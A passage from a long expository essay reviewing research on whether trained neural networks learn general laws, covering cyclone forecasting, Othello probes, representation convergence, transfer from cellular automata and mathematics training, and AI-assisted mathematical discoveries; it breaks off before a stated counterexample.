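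Newer models do much better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compares three of them with the main physics-based forecasting system in Europe. The best, FGN, predicted the storm's position more accurately than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, although it still made the strongest winds too weak. It also got the relation between wind and pressure roughly right. The rank correlation between a storm's highest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it didn't directly reward consistency between wind and pressure. But rank correlation is a looser test than the balance equation, because a model can get the ordering right while matching the wrong wind to every pressure.

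Underestimating winds is avoidable too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in August 2026, describes a model that was also trained on a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of storms' paths, strength and size are as accurate as those the leading operational models make a day or more closer to the event.

These gains concern storms like those in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, from April 2026, found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, a rainfall study from October 2026, calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

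### When accuracy is evidence of a law

An accurate prediction supports the claim that a network has found a law only if simpler methods would have got it wrong. Fitting an ellipse is enough to predict the orbit of a lone planet, and looking up related proteins is enough to predict the structure of most natural proteins. A network that gets these right may have learned the law, but its accuracy gives no particular reason to think so. Better tests use cases where the law and the simpler method give different predictions, such as planets that disturb each other's orbits, a protein binding site full of bulky amino acids, or a storm stronger than any on record.

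A network can also fail such a test for other reasons. Vafa and colleagues' network had a poor map of space, and the protein systems received almost the same inputs before and after the change. A network also might not need the law for the task it was trained on. For example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it for simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though their internal models were inaccurate. For agents that learned from images, the predictions for the pole and cart drifted from the truth within 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Each agent had only one task, so the theorem that agents with many goals must contain a world model doesn't apply to them.

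A network can also learn a pattern that is more general than a table of cases but narrower than a universal law. FourCastNet learned one that generalized from one ocean to another, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think that accurate prediction alone will not get networks much further. They define a good explanation as a small set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for many observations, and argue that training must encourage networks to organise what they learn in this way. They call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. But Liu and colleagues' reply suggests that part of the gap came from the coordinates, and that training on the orbits alone did not favour Newton's law. Liu and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a short window, but they could do so only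 because they already knew what kind of law to look for. A scientist studying an unexplained system would not know this.

Richer data might have the same effect without that knowledge. If simulated planets pulled on one another, a network could not predict their orbits perfectly with fixed ellipses, so training for accuracy would favour something closer to Newton's law. Neither orbit study tested this.

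## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can find out what a network has learned by testing it on unusual cases or by looking inside it, where they can read and change any number it computes. If the network has learned a rule, the quantities that the rule needs should be encoded somewhere in those numbers.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

A unit's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict a property of the input. Researchers fit the probe's weights on some inputs and test them on others, without changing the network.

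In the four-unit network for the digit sequence, for example, the first layer's activations for 5 and 8 are 13, 4 and 3. The second activation minus the third is 1 whenever the two digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise, so a probe with the weights 0, 1 and −1 can detect whether there is a ten to drop. If the layer also had a spare unit that copied the first digit, and the next layer didn't use it, a probe could read the digit from that unit perfectly even though the unit had no effect on the answer.

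To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity, which they call an intervention. Lowering the second activation from 4 to 3 stops the probe from detecting a ten and changes the network's answer from 3 to 13. Changing the spare unit has no effect.

A complex probe may also be able to compute the answer itself, because even a network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

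### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input for each game was a list of symbols, with a different symbol for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in it indicated that there was a board. The transformer's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

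Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained only on games that began with three of them still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. A linear probe got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

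For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average after the edit was 0.06. The network was never trained on a game that led to such a board, so it must have computed the moves from its internal representation of the board.

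The linear probe had failed because it was set up to identify each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so predicting its colour requires knowing both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Clark and Thornton called this kind of relation type-2, and a linear probe can't compute it. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was now enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, and the network's moves changed accordingly.

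So this network has a world model and uses it, but the world model doesn't account for all of its play. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, and a simpler test may be enough to tell which empty squares are playable.

The network also doesn't seem to use a general procedure to work out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report from 2024, describes a unit that responds when someone has just played on square A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The unit pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Other units recognise arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Units in just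 three layers recognised about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly.

The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a large collection of local rules. A reader replied that a transformer may have few other ways to track the board. A person updates the board after every move, starting from the previous board. The network finishes its board only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that result when they process the next move. With eight layers for up to 60 moves, it can't carry out the updates one after another. So gradient descent may have found something close to the best solution for that architecture, but the network still stores much the same rule many times, once for each place where it applies.

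Other networks represent more than the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the activations of the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represented the best moves for later turns. In some positions, the network's choice of move depended heavily on these representations.

### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

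An Othello player can see everything that matters to the game, but most data have causes that a learner can't observe. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked what a network should represent in that case. Their simplest example is a process that keeps repeating three steps: a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next and can only assign a probability to each.

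At first, each step has a probability of one third. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It can't have been the fixed 0. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random digit does so half the time, so the odds are two to one that it was the fixed 1 and that the random digit comes next. Continuing like this gives the following beliefs:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
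|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, if *η* is the list of probabilities before a digit *x*, the new list is

*η*′ = *ηT*ₓ / (the sum of the entries of *ηT*ₓ),

where *T*ₓ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the chance that a process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to state *j*.

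After both 01 and 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. A network that had to predict only the next digit could treat the two cases alike. Keeping them apart helps when it must also predict later digits, although a transformer could instead look back at the original digits when making those predictions.

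Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another three-state process, for which the ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They then fitted a linear probe to predict these beliefs from the network's 64 final activations, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The probe wasn't creating the fractal by itself, because when they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, its best fit put every point near the centre of the triangle.

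Another experiment used two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ. The ideal predictor can hold 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The network represented these beliefs differently, but this was visible only when its layers were analyzed together. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) but matched differences in the next-bit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31).

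This is good evidence that training to predict one token can produce a record of the hidden state behind the data. But Shai and colleagues used processes with only three to five states, and they didn't test whether the networks use these beliefs to make predictions. For ordinary text, the full list of probabilities would be longer than the network's list of activations, so a language model would have to store a compressed version. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such triangles, and their equivalents with more corners, in large pretrained language models. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

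### Whether networks become alike

If many different networks found the structure behind their data, we might expect their representations to be similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Few representations suit many tasks, so training on more tasks should leave fewer suitable representations, and a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one.

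Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which items each one represents as similar. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the fifth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those ten captions belong to any of the ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

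The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also matched one another more closely. The similarity was modest, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks using the similarities between all items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with network size even when the two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which leaves more room for chance resemblance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score between any two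 layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculating the score each time. They chose a threshold *τ* that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, then converted each real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if it was below *τ*. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose consistently with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models therefore increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

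Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions instead of 1,024, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though the models still agreed about broad categories. With so many candidates, a vision model may match a picture of a car with others taken from the same angle, while a language model may match the picture's caption with others that name the same model of car. Two models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement when the collection grew.

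Later work has tried to reconcile these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between which items are related and how far apart they are. It linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened as the test required closer agreement on distances. The paper concluded that convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is largely the same as the old one.

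Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction for size. On one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a positive trend in CKA (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers, the trend remained positive. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of items, which seems right. They also attribute at least part of the drop in the larger collection to the number of items, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand.

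Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why two models could match on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items. Suppose both models represent lemons and limes as sour, round fruits, but one gives more weight to colour. Lemons and limes share so many attributes that they will be neighbours in both models, but the distance from a lemon to a yellow tennis ball will differ. Bangachev and colleagues also found that representations of common words match more closely across models than those of rare words, as one would expect if models learn rare words less precisely.

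### Whether agreement means being right

Some agreement between networks exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that training had made them less alike. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for versions with random weights. Scores for shared neighbours were 0.435 for the trained models and 0.592 for the untrained ones.

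The likely reason is that all the models were given the same problems. Even random weights tend to give similar activations to similar texts, so untrained models can agree because of the texts' surface features. Surface features can't easily explain agreement between a model of pictures and a model of captions, because pictures and captions have none in common. That agreement is better evidence that both models have learned something about the contents of the pictures. But people wrote the captions, so the agreement may reflect human categories, which are only one way of dividing up the world.

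Models can also be alike when they are wrong. Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right.

They also tested whether the models use what they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to another model, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63% of the time. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This fits the warning that a network may not use what a probe can read, but it is weak evidence because the probe did little better than guessing the more common outcome.

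Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose the same pattern of activations appears when a network is shown a dog and when it is shown a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show which. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers need to study its causal role. The edits to the Othello network tested that role, but comparisons of similarity don't.

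Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they represent reality correctly. Two networks that both fitted ellipses to planetary orbits could agree perfectly without either finding Newton's law of gravitation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the networks learned from very different data, and strongest when someone has also checked what they agree on against the world.

### The same output from different insides

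Two networks can also give identical answers while organising their knowledge differently. Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that better performance needn't mean better representations. They think gradient descent tends to produce representations that are fractured (one idea is split into unconnected copies) and entangled (behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other). For example, a network that draws a symmetrical face might store each half separately. The drawing would be perfect, but an attempt to widen both eyes might widen only one and distort the mouth.

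Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, so what each unit contributes can also be shown as a picture. They compared networks that evolved in an open-ended search, where nobody set the final picture as a goal, to networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The evolved networks were much closer to having one part for each feature. This shows that the same output can come from very different representations, but a network that learns only one picture doesn't need to reuse anything, and shared parts would be more useful in a network that learns many varied tasks.

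*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the claim formally. Two representations can be equivalent on everything researchers have observed and still respond differently to an intervention. By contrast, an experiment in *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) suggests that training all of a network's connections can prevent entanglement. In a task with two hidden quantities to infer, a network trained this way kept the quantities separate, while one with only its input and output connections trained gradually mixed them up. This result counts against the idea that training always leaves representations entangled, though it doesn't directly test Kumar and colleagues' claim.

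The Othello network's record of the board is orderly enough that a simple edit can flip a disc, but the network seems to work out that record from hundreds of local rules, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues mean by fractured. The networks that learned modular addition are more orderly, since they place all 113 numbers on the same few circles. In large language models, researchers have too few examples that pass an intervention test to say whether orderly or fractured representations are more typical.

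Fragments can work very well when there are enough of them, but they aren't guaranteed to cover every case. After training on 20 million games of Othello, the network still picks an illegal move about once in 10,000 moves, while a short program that applied the rules would never pick one.

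## Whether structure learned on one task helps on others

AlphaZero's chess network plays better than any person, but it can't play Go. DeepMind used the same training method for both games but had to train a separate network for each. So a network can find a great deal of structure in one domain and remain narrow. What it learns may not even help with another quantity in the same domain, as with the orbit network that predicted positions almost perfectly but learned forces badly. Structure can make a network generally intelligent only if it transfers, meaning that training on one task makes another easier to learn or improves performance on it.

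Training on games alone doesn't seem to help much on other tasks. In *Gym-V* (2026), models trained on one game improved mainly at that game. Training on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

### From cellular automata to chess

If some kinds of structure are useful everywhere, training on data that have nothing to do with a task might still help with it. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested this with elementary cellular automata. Under Rule 110, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. A single 1 then develops like this:

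| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each rule, using 60 rows of 100 cells at a time. Each copy read the earlier rows and predicted the next one, or in some runs the row five steps later. They then froze the inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks, so the inner layers had to be useful without further training. The tasks included predicting how coloured shapes on a grid would change and the next move in chess games between strong players.

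Models trained on rules that settle into uniform or repeating patterns did worst on average. The more complex an automaton's output, the faster the model trained on it learned the easy version of the shapes task (*r* = 0.73). The correlation was weaker for the hard version, where the shapes also turned and moved (0.39), and for accuracy at chess (0.44). Models trained on some chaotic rules also did poorly on the two harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data lie between order and chaos. This fits the idea behind epiplexity that a learner can extract little from data that are trivial or look random.

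The evidence that too much chaos hurts is thin. Zhang and colleagues name three chaotic rules on which trained models did badly, and two of them, 105 and 150, compute the parity of three neighbouring cells or its opposite. Those two models may have done badly because gradient descent has trouble with parity, not because the data were too random. The evidence that structure matters is better. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows, which keeps the patterns within each row but hides the rule, the models took much longer to learn the easy shapes task.

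### From cellular automata to language

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer automata to prepare models for text. Each automaton is a 12 × 12 grid, with each cell in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights sets a cell's next state based on the 3 × 3 block around it. Every sequence uses a new random network, so a model has to work out each rule from the earlier grids instead of memorising one. Lee and colleagues discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less, which removed the simplest ones.

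After 164 million automata tokens, the models trained on ordinary web text, mathematical web pages or code. Their final perplexity was about 4 to 6% lower than that of models that started from random weights, and they reached those models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the automata tokens. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, final perplexity on web text was 13.82 instead of 14.66. This means the loss was 0.085 bits per token lower, or about 2%.

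Starting with automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network mostly learns local patterns early in its training on text, whereas every automaton requires it to infer a rule. Another reason the extra text did so little is that the models later trained on about nine billion tokens of web text, so it added almost nothing new.

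The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. In these results, a question counts as solved if at least one of the model's tries is right, and the text used for comparison is an equal amount of educational web pages:

| Test | Tries | Random start | Text first | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6% | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
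| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| BigBench-Lite (mixed reasoning) | 1 | 15.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.5% |

The large gain on BigBench-Lite appears only when the model gets several tries, which suggests that its answers became more varied but not more reliable. Starting with educational text produced most of that gain. The improvement on GSM8K is small but appears at every number of tries.

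Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. Resetting them to random weights before training on text hurt performance the most. Keeping the weights of the layers that process each token separately made little difference for code and did some harm for web text. After training on automata, the networks also had 22 times as many induction heads as networks with random weights. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" once, an induction head helps to predict "Okafor" after the next "Dr". Training on text produces induction heads too, so training on automata may only produce them sooner.

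The best complexity for the automaton data depended on what the network trained on next. Web text benefited most from automaton data that gzip compressed to more than 50% of its original size, and code from data that compressed to 30–40%. The web text is also less compressible than the code, shrinking to 60–70% of its size compared with 32% for the code.

### Reusable computations or better starting weights

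Automata training may give a network computations that text also requires, such as looking back and copying. It may instead leave the weights in a state that makes gradient descent faster on almost any task, as better-scaled random weights do. Structure from one domain is helping in another only in the first case.

Lee and colleagues tested a simple version of the second explanation on a model with 400 million weights. Its perplexity was 17.83 from a random start and 16.32 after automata training. When they instead gave it random weights with the same basic statistics as the automata-trained ones, its perplexity was 17.77, only 4% of the improvement from automata training.

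In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found more evidence for reusable computations. They trained small transformers on the output of simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, and this helped when they then trained the models on other tasks. Most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences also removed the benefit.

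The benefits were also specific to particular tasks, rather than coming from a starting point that was better for everything. Training on balanced brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. A model with no preparation scored 76% on adding numbers written backwards. Training first on Rule 110 raised that to 91%, but training first on removing duplicates lowered it to 45%. Jiang and colleagues then built a network from the attention layers of the model trained on removing duplicates and the remaining layers of the Rule 110 model. After further training, it averaged 89% on four tasks, compared with 57% for a network without preparation.

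A warm-up on procedures amounting to 0.3% of the text let larger models reach the same loss with 55% of the usual web text. In these models, the layers that process each token separately accounted for more of the benefit for language than the attention layers did. Lee and colleagues found the opposite, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

The results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. The researchers trained small models first on artificial grammars, piano music, automata or proteins, and then on a modest amount of English, Dutch and Chinese. Training first on music, grammars or one of the two sets of automata clearly lowered the loss on language. But training first on random numbers also lowered it slightly. Random numbers have no structure to transfer, so that part of the gain must come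 from better starting weights. The models whose weights changed least during language training had the lowest loss, which could be explained by either transferred structure or better starting weights.

The lower loss also didn't reliably lead to better scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. English Wikipedia beat all the other preparations on loss and the tests. The Wikipedia result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but Veitsman and colleagues had much less text for the main training, so extra text helped more.

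Better starting values for the weights probably explain a small part of the benefit, and the arrangement of the weights most of it. But the shuffling tests can't show whether that arrangement carries out a useful computation or just makes learning faster. Freezing the layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a stricter test, because frozen layers can help only through what they already compute. Another test would be to wait until after the text training, disable the induction heads that came from automata, and see whether the advantage disappears. Very long training would also help separate the two explanations, since a head start should eventually stop mattering. In the longest run that Lee and colleagues report, the advantage in perplexity lasted through 98 billion tokens, but large language models train on trillions.

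### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Developers often use mathematics and programming for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If this training improves reasoning in general, scores in other subjects should also rise.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains didn't carry over to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. A copy trained to imitate a larger model's solutions fell from 69% to 42% at following instructions. A copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 70%, and improved from 30% to 41% at programming and from 43% to 58% on hard science questions.

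Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used mathematics problems from the same collection for reinforcement learning on the same model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The two models often moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen before → after | Gemma before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
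| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some apparent transfer only reflects how a model presents its answers. On the planning test, Huan and colleagues scored the Qwen model at 10.7% before training, while a later study scored it at 54.3%. Both groups got about 66% after training, so most of the gain in the earlier study probably came from how the researchers ran the test. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its base model scored 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it didn't put its answers in the required form. Imitation training raised the score to 55% and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%, but only the last ten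 points are good evidence of transfer.

The most negative result comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in others. These averages are noisy, since eight of the models got worse even in their own subjects. Even so, training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics themselves, the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened before levelling off. That model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it may have had less general improvement left to gain than the untuned Qwen model.

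Even between mathematics and code, learning doesn't reliably transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9% to as much as 24% but made it worse at programming.

Mathematics scores may rise too easily to be good evidence of transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on any of four subjects improved mathematics, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. *MARO* (2026) reports higher mathematics scores after training on simulated social interaction. But according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models learn a lot of mathematics in pre-training, and even spurious rewards can bring it out. If so, the gain in *MARO* doesn't show that mathematics and social interaction share much structure. However, *Non-vacuous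 Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on other subjects did little for mathematics or harmed it.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses. They suppose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies it prefers. With a single training problem *x*, the chance of picking strategy *z* on a new problem *x*′ becomes proportional to

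*π*₀(*z*|*x*′) × (*π*(*z*|*x*)/*π*₀(*z*|*x*))ᶜ,

where *π*₀ is the chance before training, *π* is the chance after it, and *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose a model picks algebra or trial and error with equal probability, and training on *x* raises algebra to 90%. If *c* is 1/2, algebra rises to 75% on the new problem. This helps if algebra works there. If only trial and error works, the model now picks the right strategy 25% of the time instead of 50%.

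Their measurements partly support this. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. Training raised its single-try accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once and the trained model 83%. On BoxNet, a puzzle the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. That looks like a new ability, but training could instead have made a very rare strategy more common.

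If this explanation is right, most of what carries over from mathematics is a preference among strategies the model had already learned from text, so the breadth comes from pre-training. But Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed set of strategies, so their theory can't rule out that training also creates new ones. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Sampling the untrained model many more times on those questions would show how many of these strategies were really new.

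## Mathematical and scientific discoveries by trained systems

In 2026, trained systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. They couldn't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before, so trained systems can find structure that people had missed. The results differ in how far that structure was from existing knowledge and in how much of the work the model did.

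### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*. A finer grid gives more. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², most points in a large unit grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better.

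In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved that, for some fixed *δ* above zero, the number of pairs can reach *n*^(1+*δ*) for infinitely many *n*. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

Algebraists treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. A natural next step is to choose another number system of this kind and let the numbers in it grow. Sawin explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that this gives the same bound in every system, so there seemed to be no reason to try more complicated ones. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and used more and more complicated systems, in which each number corresponds to *f* points in the plane. The amount by which the unit distances outnumber the points then grows exponentially with *f*.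 Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist.

One of the paper's contributors, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of this direction, but considered it too likely to fail. Another, Thomas Bloom, says a person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and a good knowledge of the relevant theory. Few people had all four. The record of the model's reasoning shows that it tried many ideas for a counterexample in quick succession and worked methodically once it reached the right one.

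Tim Gowers, who also contributed, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the remaining work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. Ten bits of hints add about a thousand to the difficulty, and thirty bits add about a billion. The hint "look for a counterexample" would normally count as one bit, but it counted for more here because so few people expected one to exist. Gowers guesses that this proof would need a fairly short list of hints. AI may have an advantage on such problems because it can draw on a vast literature and spend time on unlikely ideas.

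### Three points with the same image

The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function doesn't flatten or fold space near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial function can then always undo it. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, two famous mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

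In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

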